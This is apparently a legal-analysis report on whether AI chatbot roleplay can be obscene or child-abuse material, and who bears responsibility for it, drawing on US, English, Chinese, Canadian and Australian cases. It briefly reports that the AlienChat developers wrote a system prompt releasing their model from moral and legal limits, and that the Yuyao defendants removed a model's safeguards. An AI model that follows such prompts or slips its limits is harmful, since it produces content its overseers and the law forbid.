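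The session is a better unit, but a user can start a new one at the mill door, which makes the 20-turn scene a whole session with a share of 60%. A session can also combine unrelated requests, such as a soup recipe, help with a tax form and the mill scene. That conversation is closer to a newspaper than to a novel, and the Fifth Circuit suggested in *McAuliffe* that newspapers may need separate treatment because their parts are less connected. The best unit for a court is probably the continuous story, whether it takes up part of a session or several sessions.

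Even then, someone has to decide which text belongs to the story. If the user asked for Corvin's speech at the mill five times and kept the mildest version, a prosecutor would want the jury to see all five, since the company transmitted all of them. The user would say that a novelist's rejected drafts are not part of the novel. The user has the better argument about what the work is, but the prosecutor could answer that each rejected version was a separate transmission, much like the extracts in *Kahm*.

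A filter's result also depends on when it checks the conversation. In Ilse's session, the mill scene comes after 120 turns of adventure. If the user had begun at the mill and continued with the same adventure, the finished story would contain the same proportion of explicit text. But a filter checking at turn 20 would find that 12 of the 20 turns were explicit, and the betrayal would not yet have been written. Because a filter has to act before the story is finished, companies may judge a smaller unit than a court would. They are free to do so because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private firms.

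A trial over a very long session would also raise the question of how much the jury must read. Prosecutors may not always have to present everything. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Steven Deason (11th Cir. July 2020)* (2020) reports that an appeals court accepted a witness's description of some videos, with corroborating screenshots, in place of the videos. Summarizing a video that shows only sex probably loses little, but twelve turns taken from Ilse's session would leave out the whole basis for arguing that the scene has value, so her lawyer should insist that the jury read the rest. The risk of losing such context grows when a court judges many users at once, as a Shanghai court did from a sample of chats.

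### Where serious value could come from

Once a court has determined what counts as the work, it must decide whether a reasonable person would find serious value in it. Defenders of a roleplay might point to the user's purpose, the plot and characters, or something the user learned.

Purpose counts for least unless it shows in the text. In *Kois* the justices thought "Sex Poem" had "some of the earmarks of an attempt at serious art", and they gave that some weight even though they said many readers would think the author had failed. They found the attempt in the poem's content and placement, not in anything the author said about it. If a user opens with "this is research for my novel" and then asks for nothing except sex, that sentence no more redeems the text than the flyleaf quotation would. Neither does a system prompt that calls the service literary. But a user who corrects Corvin's dialect,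 rewrites a weak speech and brings back a detail from fifty turns earlier gives a jury evidence of an attempt. Company reviewers face the same problem wherever a policy permits more in a creative context, as OpenAI's does.

Plot is stronger evidence, and its near-absence counted against the stories in *Arthur*, but a work does not need one. The justices called "Sex Poem" a "play-by-play account" of intercourse and still protected it. Character can count as much as plot. A scene in which Ilse gradually lets someone see that she is afraid might be worth reading even if nothing at the mill affected the journey. The *Miller* test requires serious value in the work as a whole, so the explicit turns do not have to contain it themselves. But they need some connection to the part that does, or they begin to look like the sham the Fifth Circuit described.

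Educational material can also keep a work from being obscene, but a small amount may not be enough. The Fifth Circuit recalled its earlier case about twelve magazines that Mike Thevis distributed. Six of them mixed pornographic pictures with short stories and discussions of censorship, photography and sexual problems in marriage. Those six were not obscene under the more lenient *Memoirs* standard, but all twelve were obscene under *Miller*. A few sentences about contraception in the middle of the mill scene would probably do little to protect it today. A conversation in which an adult practises telling a partner what they do and don't want has a stronger claim to serious value, because the frank language is the subject of the lesson.

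A private session like Ilse's also lacks the outside evidence, such as reviews, prizes and sales, that judges can consider when they assess a film or magazine. The *McAuliffe* judges, for example, noted that about 950 American libraries subscribed to *Playboy*. Such evidence is not essential, and it did not save *Penthouse*. But without it, a defendant depends almost entirely on the transcript and an expert willing to discuss the transcript.

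#### Text with no single author

Nobody planned all of Ilse's story. The user wrote half the turns without knowing what Corvin would say, and a model generated the other half from what was in the document at that point. Some people will think that text made this way cannot have serious literary value.

The *Miller* test does not support such a general rule. Jurors judge the work, and they need not identify an author or approve of how someone made it. Actors improvise scenes that audiences take seriously. Much of the offending text in *Penthouse* came from readers' letters, but the Fifth Circuit still weighed it as part of the magazine because the publisher had chosen to print it. Text from several contributors can therefore count in a work's favour as well as against it.

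Private writing doesn't automatically lack value either, although no court has had to say so in a case like this. Darrin Miller's lawyers warned against concluding that private letters can never have literary or other value. The Fourth Circuit judges declined to discuss the point because the defence had barely developed it, and they saw no value in his letter anyway.

The lack of a single author makes value harder for the defence to prove, because an expert on Ilse's session may be unable to explain what Corvin's speeches were for. The defence can still succeed, because the user's half of the story shows a person's choices throughout.

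### Does it matter that the reader takes part?

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law that prohibited selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state had argued that interactive games raise special problems because a player takes part in the violence and decides how it turns out.

Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, reasoned that video games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with the game's world. He noted that letting an audience decide what happens was not new, because children had been choosing which page to turn to since at least 1969, when *The Adventures of You: Sugarcane Island* was published. He also quoted Judge Posner's view that all literature is interactive, and that "the better it is, the more interactive".

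This helps someone defending a roleplay, because it rules out the argument that a text stops being protected speech once the reader helps to steer it. But it does not show that the roleplay has serious value. Scalia wrote that cheap novels and tawdry television are as much speech as Dante's *Divine Comedy*, so a game did not need merit to be protected. Obscenity is one of the few exceptions he recognised, and a work's merit can decide an obscenity case. He also stressed that the exception covers only depictions of sexual conduct, which the mill scene contains.

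The comparison with *Sugarcane Island* is also weaker than it looks. A child chooses among passages that an author wrote in advance, and a censor could read every possible ending in an afternoon, but Corvin's next speech does not exist until the user asks for it. Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the California law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He warned against assuming that a new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing", and noted that players could create their own characters and change the course of events. *It's All Fun and Games Until Someone Gets Hurt*, a law journal article, also criticises the majority for examining interactivity only briefly, and argues that future games may require courts to reconsider the ruling.

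Alito's caution fits chatbots better than it fitted the games of 2011. The California law applied to a game if "the range of options available to a player" included killing or sexually assaulting a human figure, so what counted was everything the game allowed, whether or not a particular player did it. Someone could in principle check all the options in a game with a fixed set of scenes. Applied to a chatbot, the same wording would cover any text that some user might manage to obtain, and a company could never list it all. The justices did not consider this difficulty because nobody had raised it.

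### Literature or a service?

Ilse's session looks like literature. It has the characters, dialogue and plot that Scalia listed, and its use of "you" has a precedent in Cleland's *Fanny Hill*, which is written as letters from Fanny to an unnamed lady. A person who spends 200 turns inventing a flooded kingdom is telling a story in any ordinary sense, and it would be odd for the story to lose its protection because a machine wrote part of it.

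Literary form alone may not be enough to protect a particular session. *Suite 69* was a book, and its form did not protect it. The lady addressed in *Fanny Hill* is part of the fiction, whereas the "you" in a roleplay may be a real person who wants Corvin to respond to them. Many sessions have little beyond names and dialogue. These are fair objections to particular sessions and reasons to read the transcript carefully, but they don't justify excluding roleplay from literature in advance.

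The rival view is that a roleplay is a service. A user may pay every month for a partner who answers at once and adapts to the user's tastes, and may never reread the exchange. On this view, any value lies in the company or arousal while it lasts, and judging the transcript as prose would be like judging a counselling session by its written record. This describes how some people use companion chatbots (those designed or used for a continuing relationship) better than a comparison with novels does.

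Calling roleplay a service, however, makes little difference to whether obscenity law applies. Recorded sexual messages that callers paid to hear by telephone were plainly a service, but in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989) the Supreme Court treated them as speech. Congress could ban the obscene messages, but it could not ban merely indecent ones for adults. A court would therefore have to apply the *Miller* test to the words that Corvin "spoke", whatever it called the business. Thinking of roleplay as a service draws attention to matters outside that test, such as a user's age or dependence on a character, which a legislature can regulate without deciding whether the roleplay is literature.

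The literary view fits the *Miller* test better, because jurors have to judge a work and a transcript is the only work they have. But a user who wants only the twelve explicit turns, with no river and no map, may end up with text that has no serious value, whichever unit the jury considers. Even that text would probably not be obscene, because a jury today is unlikely to find a consensual scene between two adults patently offensive.

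## Is a private chat with a machine a publication, and who is responsible for it?

Most obscenity offences consist of doing something with obscene text, such as selling, sending or publishing it; the text is not illegal simply because it exists. Before convicting anyone over a private conversation with a chatbot, a court would have to decide who did one of these things and whether one willing reader is enough of an audience.

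### Obscene matter at home

Police in Georgia had a warrant to search Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found three reels of film in a desk drawer, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts, and arrested him for possessing obscene matter. Georgia's highest court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors did not have to allege any intent to sell or show the films. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969).

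Justice Marshall wrote that people have a right to receive information and ideas whatever their social worth, and that this right carries extra weight at home. In a passage that Oxford University Press reprints, he referred to "printed or filmed matter", so his reasoning covers text. He also described Stanley as asserting a right to satisfy his "intellectual and emotional needs" at home. Marshall was writing about a private library, but the phrase also fits a companion chatbot quite well.

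Later rulings kept this right narrow. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Court held that the right to read obscene matter at home does not include a right to sell it, even to willing adults. Justice Black complained in a dissent that year that *Stanley* might end up protecting only a man who "writes salacious books in his attic, prints them in his basement" and reads them in his living room. In *United States v. Orito* (1973), the Court held that Congress may ban carrying such matter between states on a public carrier, even for personal use.

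Black's joke now describes anyone who runs a language model on a laptop and keeps the output, because the writing, printing and reading all happen at home. A user of an online chatbot is more like someone who orders a book by post, because the company's servers generate each reply and send it over the internet. Under *Whorley*, *Stanley* does not protect a person who receives obscene matter over the internet, and it has never protected the sender.

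### One listener at a time

In *Sable*, the case about recorded sexual messages by telephone, the justices unanimously protected indecent messages but upheld the ban on obscene ones by six votes to three. Each caller listened alone and by choice. That choice counted in favor of protecting indecent messages, because a caller has to take deliberate steps to hear one, whereas the father in *Pacifica* came across an indecent broadcast on his car radio. It did not protect obscene messages. Sable Communications, which sold the messages, also objected that it would have to write for the strictest community in the country. The Court replied that the company could find out where calls came from and tailor its messages to each place, at its own expense. A chatbot company could likewise vary its rules by location, although it would have to guess what a jury in each place would find offensive.

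Sable's messages were recorded before anyone called, so an English case about a live exchange is closer to roleplay. Police seized Gavin Smith's computer and found nine logs of internet relay chat, an early form of instant messaging, in which he and another person had discussed the sexual abuse of children. According to the Court of Appeal, the prosecution accepted that the conversation was fantasy, but it charged him with nine counts of publishing an obscene article under the Obscene Publications Act 1959.

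The trial judge found no case to answer. 5SAH's *The Obscene Publication Act and the Internet* (2012), a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, explains that he compared the exchange to two people talking privately in a room and thought publication required more than one recipient. When the prosecution appealed, Smith's lawyers argued that Parliament had never had internet chat in mind and had declined to add it to the Act.

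The appeal judges disagreed in *R v GS* (2012). They held that sending electronically stored data to a single recipient is sufficient publication, according to Inner Temple Library's *Regina v S (G) [2012] WLR (D) 28* (2012). They saw no sensible reason for Parliament to have exempted obscene material merely because it was likely to corrupt "only one person" (quoted in The Register, 2012). Smith then pleaded guilty.

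The blog Law and Sexuality (2012) objected that the judges had bent the law to deal with one unpleasant defendant, and that anyone who discussed sexual fantasies online might now be at risk. The worry is reasonable, since the ruling on publication did not depend on what the chat was about. But besides publication, the prosecution must show that the text would tend to deprave and corrupt its likely readers, which would be difficult for the scene between Marta the innkeeper and her guest.

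Under the reasoning in *R v GS*, a company that sends an obscene reply to one user in England has published it. The user's own messages are harder to classify. Smith wrote to a person, but a chatbot user writes to software, and if no human reads the messages, there is nobody for them to corrupt. In practice, someone may read them. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) found that operators of small companion sites, many of which are run by one developer, can see users' private logs. It describes Noé Campo going through the transcript of a conversation between a chatbot and a real person. Even so, it would be strange to say that users had published their messages to someone they did not know was there.

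### Images on a home computer

The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer accused of making images of children with Stable Diffusion, has tested how *Stanley* applies to AI output. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg and allege that he generated hundreds of such images on his own laptop. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with transferring them to a child under sixteen.

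The trial judge dismissed only the possession count, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that dismissal on 25 August 2026. The other three counts remain. The government had conceded that the charged images showed no actual child, which mattered because *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allows states to punish people for possessing sexual images of real children even at home. Because no real child was shown, the judges considered themselves bound by *Stanley* and by *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a Supreme Court ruling on virtual images.

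The panel was unanimous, as the campaign group PACT notes in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, but the judges wrote that they had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" and that only the Supreme Court could redraw them. One judge wrote separately to ask for the justices' guidance, according to *7th Circuit* (2026), a Mealey's report. The legal scholar Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the justices should now revise the *Stanley* exception.

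A home user who generates text is in a stronger position than Anderegg, because his remaining production count rests on section 1466A, which does not cover writing. Someone who generated an obscene story locally on a laptop and showed it to nobody would probably commit no federal obscenity offence, and could rely on *Stanley* if a state tried to punish possession. If the same story came from an online chatbot, both the company that sent it and the user who knowingly received it could in principle face charges under section 1462.

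### The AlienChat case

Chinese courts have convicted the makers of a text-only companion service. China's criminal law defines obscene matter as material that explicitly depicts sexual acts or openly promotes pornography, with exemptions for medical works and works of artistic value. It has no equivalent of the *Miller* test, so ordinary erotica between adults can be criminal in China when it would be lawful in the United States. The case is little help in determining what American law counts as obscene, but it is the fullest treatment so far of who produces a chatbot's words.

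Two developers, whom newspapers call Wang and Li, created AlienChat in May 2023 using an overseas language model and marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. Police arrested them in April 2024 after a user complained. Cao (2026) reports in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that by then the app had more than 116,000 users, including 24,000 paying members, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

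#### What the sample measured

Examiners randomly sampled 150 paying users, reviewed 12,495 segments of their chats, and classified 3,618 of them (29%) as obscene. Those segments involved 141 of the 150 users, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026).

Of the sampled users, 94% had at least one obscene segment, but 71% of the segments were not obscene. A prosecutor would stress the first figure, because it suggests that sexual chat was a normal use of the app. The defence could use the second to argue that users mostly talked about other things. Neither figure describes AlienChat as a whole, because the sample came from paying users, who may have wanted sexual content more than the roughly 92,000 who did not pay. Both figures also depend on the examiners' decision to count segments rather than whole conversations.

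#### The case built on the system prompt

The prosecution based its theory on AlienChat's system prompt. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the trial court found that the prompt's wording permitted explicit sexual content and released the model from moral and legal limits. The court treated this as proof of intent. It also found that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without repeated changes to the prompt, and that the developers had made those changes to help sexual conversations run more smoothly.

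Other facts supported the charge. The developers ranked characters by popularity and rewarded the people who wrote them. They reviewed the characters' background descriptions but not the conversations. The court also relied on China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI, under which a service provider bears a producer's responsibility for generated content. It found that the developers knew of those measures but did not carry out a security assessment or register the service.

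Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, disputed that Wang had intended the sexual content and that his prompt had caused it. He said Wang had edited the prompt to make the character livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that the foreign models of the time tended to give sexual replies anyway. He asked the appeal court to hear AI experts and to test whether the same prompt would necessarily lead to pornographic output.

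That test would have addressed the central issue in the case. An expert could feed the same user messages to the model under the original prompt and the edited one, repeating each many times because the replies vary, and compare the results. If 29% of the segments were obscene with the edited prompt and 25% with the original, the edits would have made little difference, and the model and its users would account for most of the content. If only 2% were obscene with the original prompt, the result would support the prosecution. No such experiment appears in the reports of the final verdict.

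#### Private chats and public harm

Zhou also argued that nobody had suffered. "These are one-on-one chats between users and AI," he told the South China Morning Post, which reported the appeal in *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. Users had steered the conversations, and nobody had shared them publicly. Users also testified that they had actively prompted the obscene replies. Zhou thought a warning or an order to fix the app would have been fairer to a start-up that had not built the underlying model.

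The trial court conceded that the chats lacked the features of dissemination, but it found serious social harm, citing the quantity of obscene material, the number of members and the money earned. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, made a related argument to China Daily that one-to-one chats may look private but the models and platforms behind them are public. This is a fair reason to regulate the business, but it doesn't establish who was harmed by a given conversation between an adult and a character, a question Zhou raised that went largely unanswered.

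Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected to the conviction on different grounds. He argued that the developers had only supplied a tool and had at most helped users to generate pornography. Since the users were not charged, he questioned punishing the developers for helping them. The trial court's theory avoids this problem by treating the developers as producers, so their guilt does not depend on a user having committed a crime. The comparison with a tool is also imperfect, because AlienChat supplied half of every conversation under instructions that the developers had written. But Yan's point about the users is still a difficulty, because their messages helped to produce the text and often asked for it.

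#### An offence that kept changing

Officials struggled to decide which crime this was. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a Beijing News report, traces the changes in the case against Wang:

- Police opened the case as illegal use of an information network, but detained Wang for producing obscene matter for profit.
- Prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating obscene matter, and for illegal use of a network.
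- Police then sent the file to prosecutors for producing obscene matter and illegal use of a network.
- Prosecutors charged Wang with disseminating obscene matter.
- The district court convicted both developers of producing it.

The appeal court opened its hearing on 14 January 2026, adjourned over the technical evidence, and sat again on 21 May. On 3 December 2026 it convicted both developers of producing *and* disseminating obscene matter for profit, and left their sentences unchanged. Newspapers reported the verdict but not the judges' reasons. The judges may have concluded that sending text to a single user is dissemination, much as the English judges did in *R v GS*. They may instead have relied on the number of users, or on the rankings and rewards that promoted the characters. The difference matters to a provider with only a handful of users, because the first explanation covers every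 chatbot reply, while the others depend on how the provider runs the service.

### Two cases from Zhejiang

In September 2026, Chinese news media reported a second conviction of AI developers, in Yuyao, Zhejiang province. Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large games company, and five others had altered a model and launched a service on an overseas platform in January 2025. Users paid to choose a character and generate sexual chat, then spent points on accompanying images. The Legal Daily (法治日报) report *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) gives the court's reasoning and the figures.

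The service charged for sexual chat as well as images (新浪财经, *篡改AI模型生成淫秽图片、色聊收费！靠淫秽内容牟利，6人获刑*, 2026), but the reported evidence consists of images. Images are easier to count than chats, and perhaps easier to agree on. A month later, a court in Jinhua, also in Zhejiang, sentenced seven people who had used AI to make obscene pictures of comic-book characters and sold them in fan groups. According to *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026), the ringleader, Chen, generated pictures repeatedly, selected and adjusted them, and sold the finished sets for 5 to 20 yuan each.

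| Case | What the defendants offered | What investigators counted | Money | Offence | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlienChat, Shanghai | Text chats with characters | 3,618 obscene segments in a sample of 12,495 | 3.63 million yuan | Producing and disseminating | 18 months and 4 years |
| Yuyao | Text chats, with images on request | Over 9,000 obscene still images in a sample of 12,500, and over 5,000 obscene animated ones | About 170,000 yuan | Producing | 3 years 1 month to 3 years 10 months |
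| Jinhua | Finished sets of images | Over 130,000 images sold | Over 160,000 yuan | Producing, copying, selling and disseminating | 8 months to 2 years, all suspended |

Chen's group chose particular pictures and sold them to other people, which obscenity law has always punished, yet they received the lightest sentences. The court cited the fact that the Jinhua defendants had no criminal records, returned their earnings and admitted guilt, so the sentences do not mean that Chinese courts regard an on-demand service as worse.

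The defendants in Yuyao argued that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had real control over the output and had directly caused it. By itself, this argument is too broad. Every chatbot user acts within a framework that a developer built, so the argument would also cover a company whose chatbot produces one explicit paragraph despite the company's best efforts. The better ground for the conviction is that Zheng's group deliberately removed the model's safeguards and charged for the resulting content.

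Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that courts should distinguish mass generation from generation on request, and public circulation from closed interaction. She also said they should discount totals that look large only because AI produces content so quickly. A chatbot can produce thousands of segments for one user in a few months, so a threshold written for pirated discs or magazines would overstate the harm.

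### Is the output speech?

American defendants can argue, as Wang and Li could not, that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. *Sable* and the *Miller* test both apply only to government restrictions on speech. If a chatbot's output were not speech, a legislature could ban merely indecent roleplay for adults without meeting either standard.

The main ruling on this came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI. Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on the service's characters and that some of their conversations with him were sexual. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report, discusses the suit in its account of how the United States has tried to govern AI companions.

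The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a right to receive its characters' speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

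Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech. She never ruled on the question because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

The case for treating the output as speech is stronger than the one the company made. *Stanley* protects a reader's right to receive ideas, and a reader has the same interest in a story whether or not a person composed every line. In roleplay, the user also writes half the text, and a person's own words are clearly speech. But a model has no view of its own to express, and a developer who cannot foresee a reply can hardly claim to have meant it. The developer's inability to foresee replies is also an argument against holding it responsible for them. A company that claims a character's words as its own protected expression in one case will find it hard to deny responsibility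 for them in the next.

Conway's distinction between design and ideas may prove more useful than an answer to the speech question. A court can examine whether a service checked users' ages, or kept a distressed child talking, without deciding whether any sentence was obscene. The distinction is less useful when the alleged defect is that a character said something sexual, because the complaint is then about the content itself.

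### How to divide the responsibility

At least four parties shape a line of roleplay, and each controls something different. Suppose a stranger wrote the description of a character named Marta, one company trained the model, another runs the app that hosts her, and a user types "go on".

The **user** controls the direction of the scene. Chinese prosecutors did not charge AlienChat's users, and an American prosecutor would have little reason to charge an adult over a private fantasy about adults. Users bear more of the responsibility when they spend thirty turns getting around a character's attempts to change the subject, and nearly all of it when they run and modify a model at home, as Anderegg allegedly did. A user who posts the result has also distributed it, regardless of whether the user or the model wrote it.

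Older law can easily handle what the **character's creator** contributes, because a character description is a finished text by an identifiable person, and many strangers may use it. Fortune China's *AI大模型刺激儿童色情业发展* (2024) reported that the site Chub AI offered more than 500 text scenarios that sexualised children. Someone who writes such a scenario decides the subject of the conversation before any user arrives. Marta's creator, who wrote only that she is fifty, widowed and dry in her humour, made no such decision and should not be responsible for what a stranger later asks her to do.

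The **model maker** is usually the party furthest removed from the chat. None of the reports on AlienChat mentions charges against the foreign company whose model it used, and the court's finding that the developers had broken through that model's limits suggests that its maker was not responsible. But in *Garcia*, Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, based on its alleged part in the underlying technology. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* describes research concluding that technology companies can face prosecution under German law if they tolerate the use of their systems to make abuse material. Toleration is a sensible test for a company that can see the abuse and cut off access, but it fits poorly once a company has released a model for anyone to download, because the company can no longer do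 either.

The **app developer** should usually bear the most responsibility, because it writes the system prompt, chooses the model, collects the money and can filter replies before anyone sees them. American obscenity law would still require proof that the developer knew the character of the material, since the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a state cannot convict a bookseller who did not know what was in a book. A prompt that invites explicit scenes is evidence of such knowledge, but not proof that the developer knew of a particular obscene reply. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from much liability for what their users post, expressly does not apply to federal obscenity prosecutions.

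Developers who read their users' logs, like those described by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, find it harder to plead ignorance, which gives a cautious developer a reason not to read them. Wang Xiaohua, of East China University of Political Science and Law, by contrast argues in Cao (2026), *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*, that companion apps should control their prompts during development and monitor content once they are running. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) dates China's rules for companion services to April 2026, too late for AlienChat. A duty to monitor would close the gap in AlienChat's review process, but the operator would have to inspect conversations that users believe are private. Automatic filters reduce the number of people who read these conversations, but they leave software to judge each scene.

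## How do rules about the person depicted apply to characters made of words?

The strictest rules on sexual content depend on who appears in it. A sexually explicit film of a child is illegal in the United States even if it is not obscene, and since 2025 publishing a realistic fake nude of an adult who did not consent has been a federal crime. People who enforce these rules can usually look at a face or a body, but a chatbot's character has neither, so the text alone determines the character's age and identity.

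### Why the American rule needs a picture

Section 2256(8) of Title 18 defines child pornography. The statute, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, covers any "visual depiction" of sexually explicit conduct that meets at least one of three conditions:

- (A) making it involved a minor engaging in that conduct;
- (B) it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is "indistinguishable from", an image of a minor engaging in it;
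- (C) someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it.

The restriction to pictures follows from *Ferber*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court based the rule on the harm to the child in the film. A film's artistic merit does not reduce that harm, so prosecutors did not have to satisfy the *Miller* test. By the same reasoning, the Court said that descriptions of sexual conduct keep their First Amendment protection if they are not obscene and do not record a live performance.

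In 1996 Congress tried to cover pictures made without a real child by extending the definition of child pornography to images of what appears to be a minor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry and others sued, arguing that the wording was vague and would discourage lawful work, according to a summary by the Hong Kong Legislative Council.

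The Supreme Court struck down the wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Kennedy wrote that purely virtual images record no crime and that making them creates no victims. The government had argued that such images might encourage abusers or help them seduce children. Kennedy answered that speech does not lose its protection merely because it tends to encourage crime. He also pointed out that one of the lovers in *Romeo and Juliet* is thirteen.

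Congress responded in 2003 with the narrower phrase "indistinguishable from". Clause (C) remained from the older law because nobody had challenged it. Its separate purpose is to protect a real child whose picture someone has altered.

A written character meets none of the three conditions. An American prosecutor charging someone over sexual text about an invented child therefore has to prove that the text is obscene, as in *Arthur*.

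### How a text gives someone an age

A text establishes a character's age through statements and hints, whereas people judging age from a photograph can all look at the same face, though they may disagree. If Marta the innkeeper is described as fifty and a user then moves the story back thirty-five years, she is fifteen from that point on, whether or not later messages mention her age. A company that forbids romance involving minors must keep track of her age for the rest of the session, even after the software has dropped the message that changed it.

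Hints about a character's age can also conflict with the stated age. A description may say a character is twenty-five, while a later turn has the same character worrying about a school report. Fantasy characters can have ages with no human equivalent, such as a two-hundred-year-old elf who counts as an adolescent among elves. Many hints are also weak evidence. Plenty of grown women are short, live with their parents or own a stuffed bear, so a rule that treated every such detail as a sign of childhood would restrict a lot of writing about adults.

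A character need not be based on a real child, but may be. For example, someone could write about a neighbour's daughter and use her real name. Clause (C) would protect her from an altered photograph, but it does not cover a story, however closely the story matches her.

### Canada's exception for private writing

Some countries apply their child-abuse laws to writing. Canada's Criminal Code covers text that advocates sexual activity with a person under eighteen. Since 2005 it has also covered text whose "dominant characteristic" is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose.

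The leading case predates that change. Police had seized photographs and stories written by John Robin Sharpe. In *R v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possession but added two exceptions, because punishing people for private writing comes close to punishing them for their thoughts. One protects text or drawings that a person makes alone and keeps solely for personal use. The other protects recordings that people make of their own lawful sexual activity and keep private. The court also read the defence of artistic merit broadly. At Sharpe's later trial, a judge acquitted him over the stories but convicted him over photographs. Parliament then widened the definition and replaced the artistic-merit defence with a narrower one that requires a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and no undue risk of harm to minors.

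The exception for private writing fits chatbots badly. Someone who uses an online service has not made the text alone, unless a judge regards the model as a tool like a word processor. The company also has a copy, so the user is not the only one who holds the text. Someone who runs a model on a laptop has a better claim to the exception. American law on possession draws much the same line between home and online use, though for a different reason.

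More than a decade later, the 2005 definition led to charges against the horror novelist Yvan Godbout. His *Hansel et Gretel* is a novel of just over 250 pages about a brother and sister who suffer many kinds of abuse, according to a case summary from the Supreme Court of Canada. Police arrested Godbout in 2018 after a citizen complained. Carolino (2020) reports in *Quebec court acquits fiction author of child pornography charges* that the disputed text included a passage in which a man sexually assaults his daughter.

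Justice Marc-André Blanchard of the Quebec Superior Court acquitted Godbout and his publisher in September 2020. He found that the law also covered literature that does not promote abuse and warned that libraries and bookshops could face charges for lending or selling such books, the radio station CJME reported. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case because it lacked jurisdiction, according to CJME, so no higher court has ruled on the question. A Quebec trial judge's ruling does not bind judges in other provinces.

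A "dominant characteristic" test should protect a long novel with a few such passages, but prosecutors still charged Godbout. For a roleplay, the result would again depend on whether a court assesses one scene or the whole session, since a description can dominate a scene without dominating the session.

Canadian judges may also consider more than body proportions. In a case about a child-like sex doll, the Quebec Court of Appeal considered what the doll was designed for as well as its visible features. By analogy, a judge could ask what a character description was written to produce, even if the description contained nothing explicit.

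### The Australian novelist

New South Wales has a broader definition. Under the state's *Crimes Act 1900*, as AustLII reproduces it, child abuse material includes anything that "depicts or describes" sexual activity involving a child, or someone who seems or "is implied to be" one, if reasonable people would find the treatment offensive in all the circumstances. Literary merit is one of several factors in deciding whether it is offensive, so a text can have literary merit and still meet the definition. The state law defines a child as someone under sixteen, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The federal definition also covers descriptions but sets the age at eighteen, according to another Mondaq article.

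In March 2025 Lauren Mastrosa, writing under a pen name, released an erotic novel online to advance readers. Its heroine is eighteen and pretends to be a toddler with an older man. Police charged Mastrosa after a complaint. Her barrister, Margaret Cunneen, argued that the book portrayed the heroine as eighteen throughout, according to The Independent's *Australian court rules that ‘undeniably offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse*.

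Magistrate Bree Chisholm read the whole 210-page book and in February 2026 found Mastrosa guilty of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material. She found that the book implied the heroine was a child even though it repeatedly referred to her as eighteen, 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026) reports. She gave particular weight to the childish language and behaviour in the sexual scenes.

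The maximum penalty was ten years in prison. At sentencing in April, Chisholm recorded a conviction but imposed only an eighteen-month community corrections order, and she placed Mastrosa on the Child Protection Register for eight years (Bolza, *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*). Twenty-one people had read the book before it was withdrawn. Mastrosa appealed against the conviction and the sentence, and the Parramatta District Court was due to take up the case in June 2026 (Bolza, *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*).

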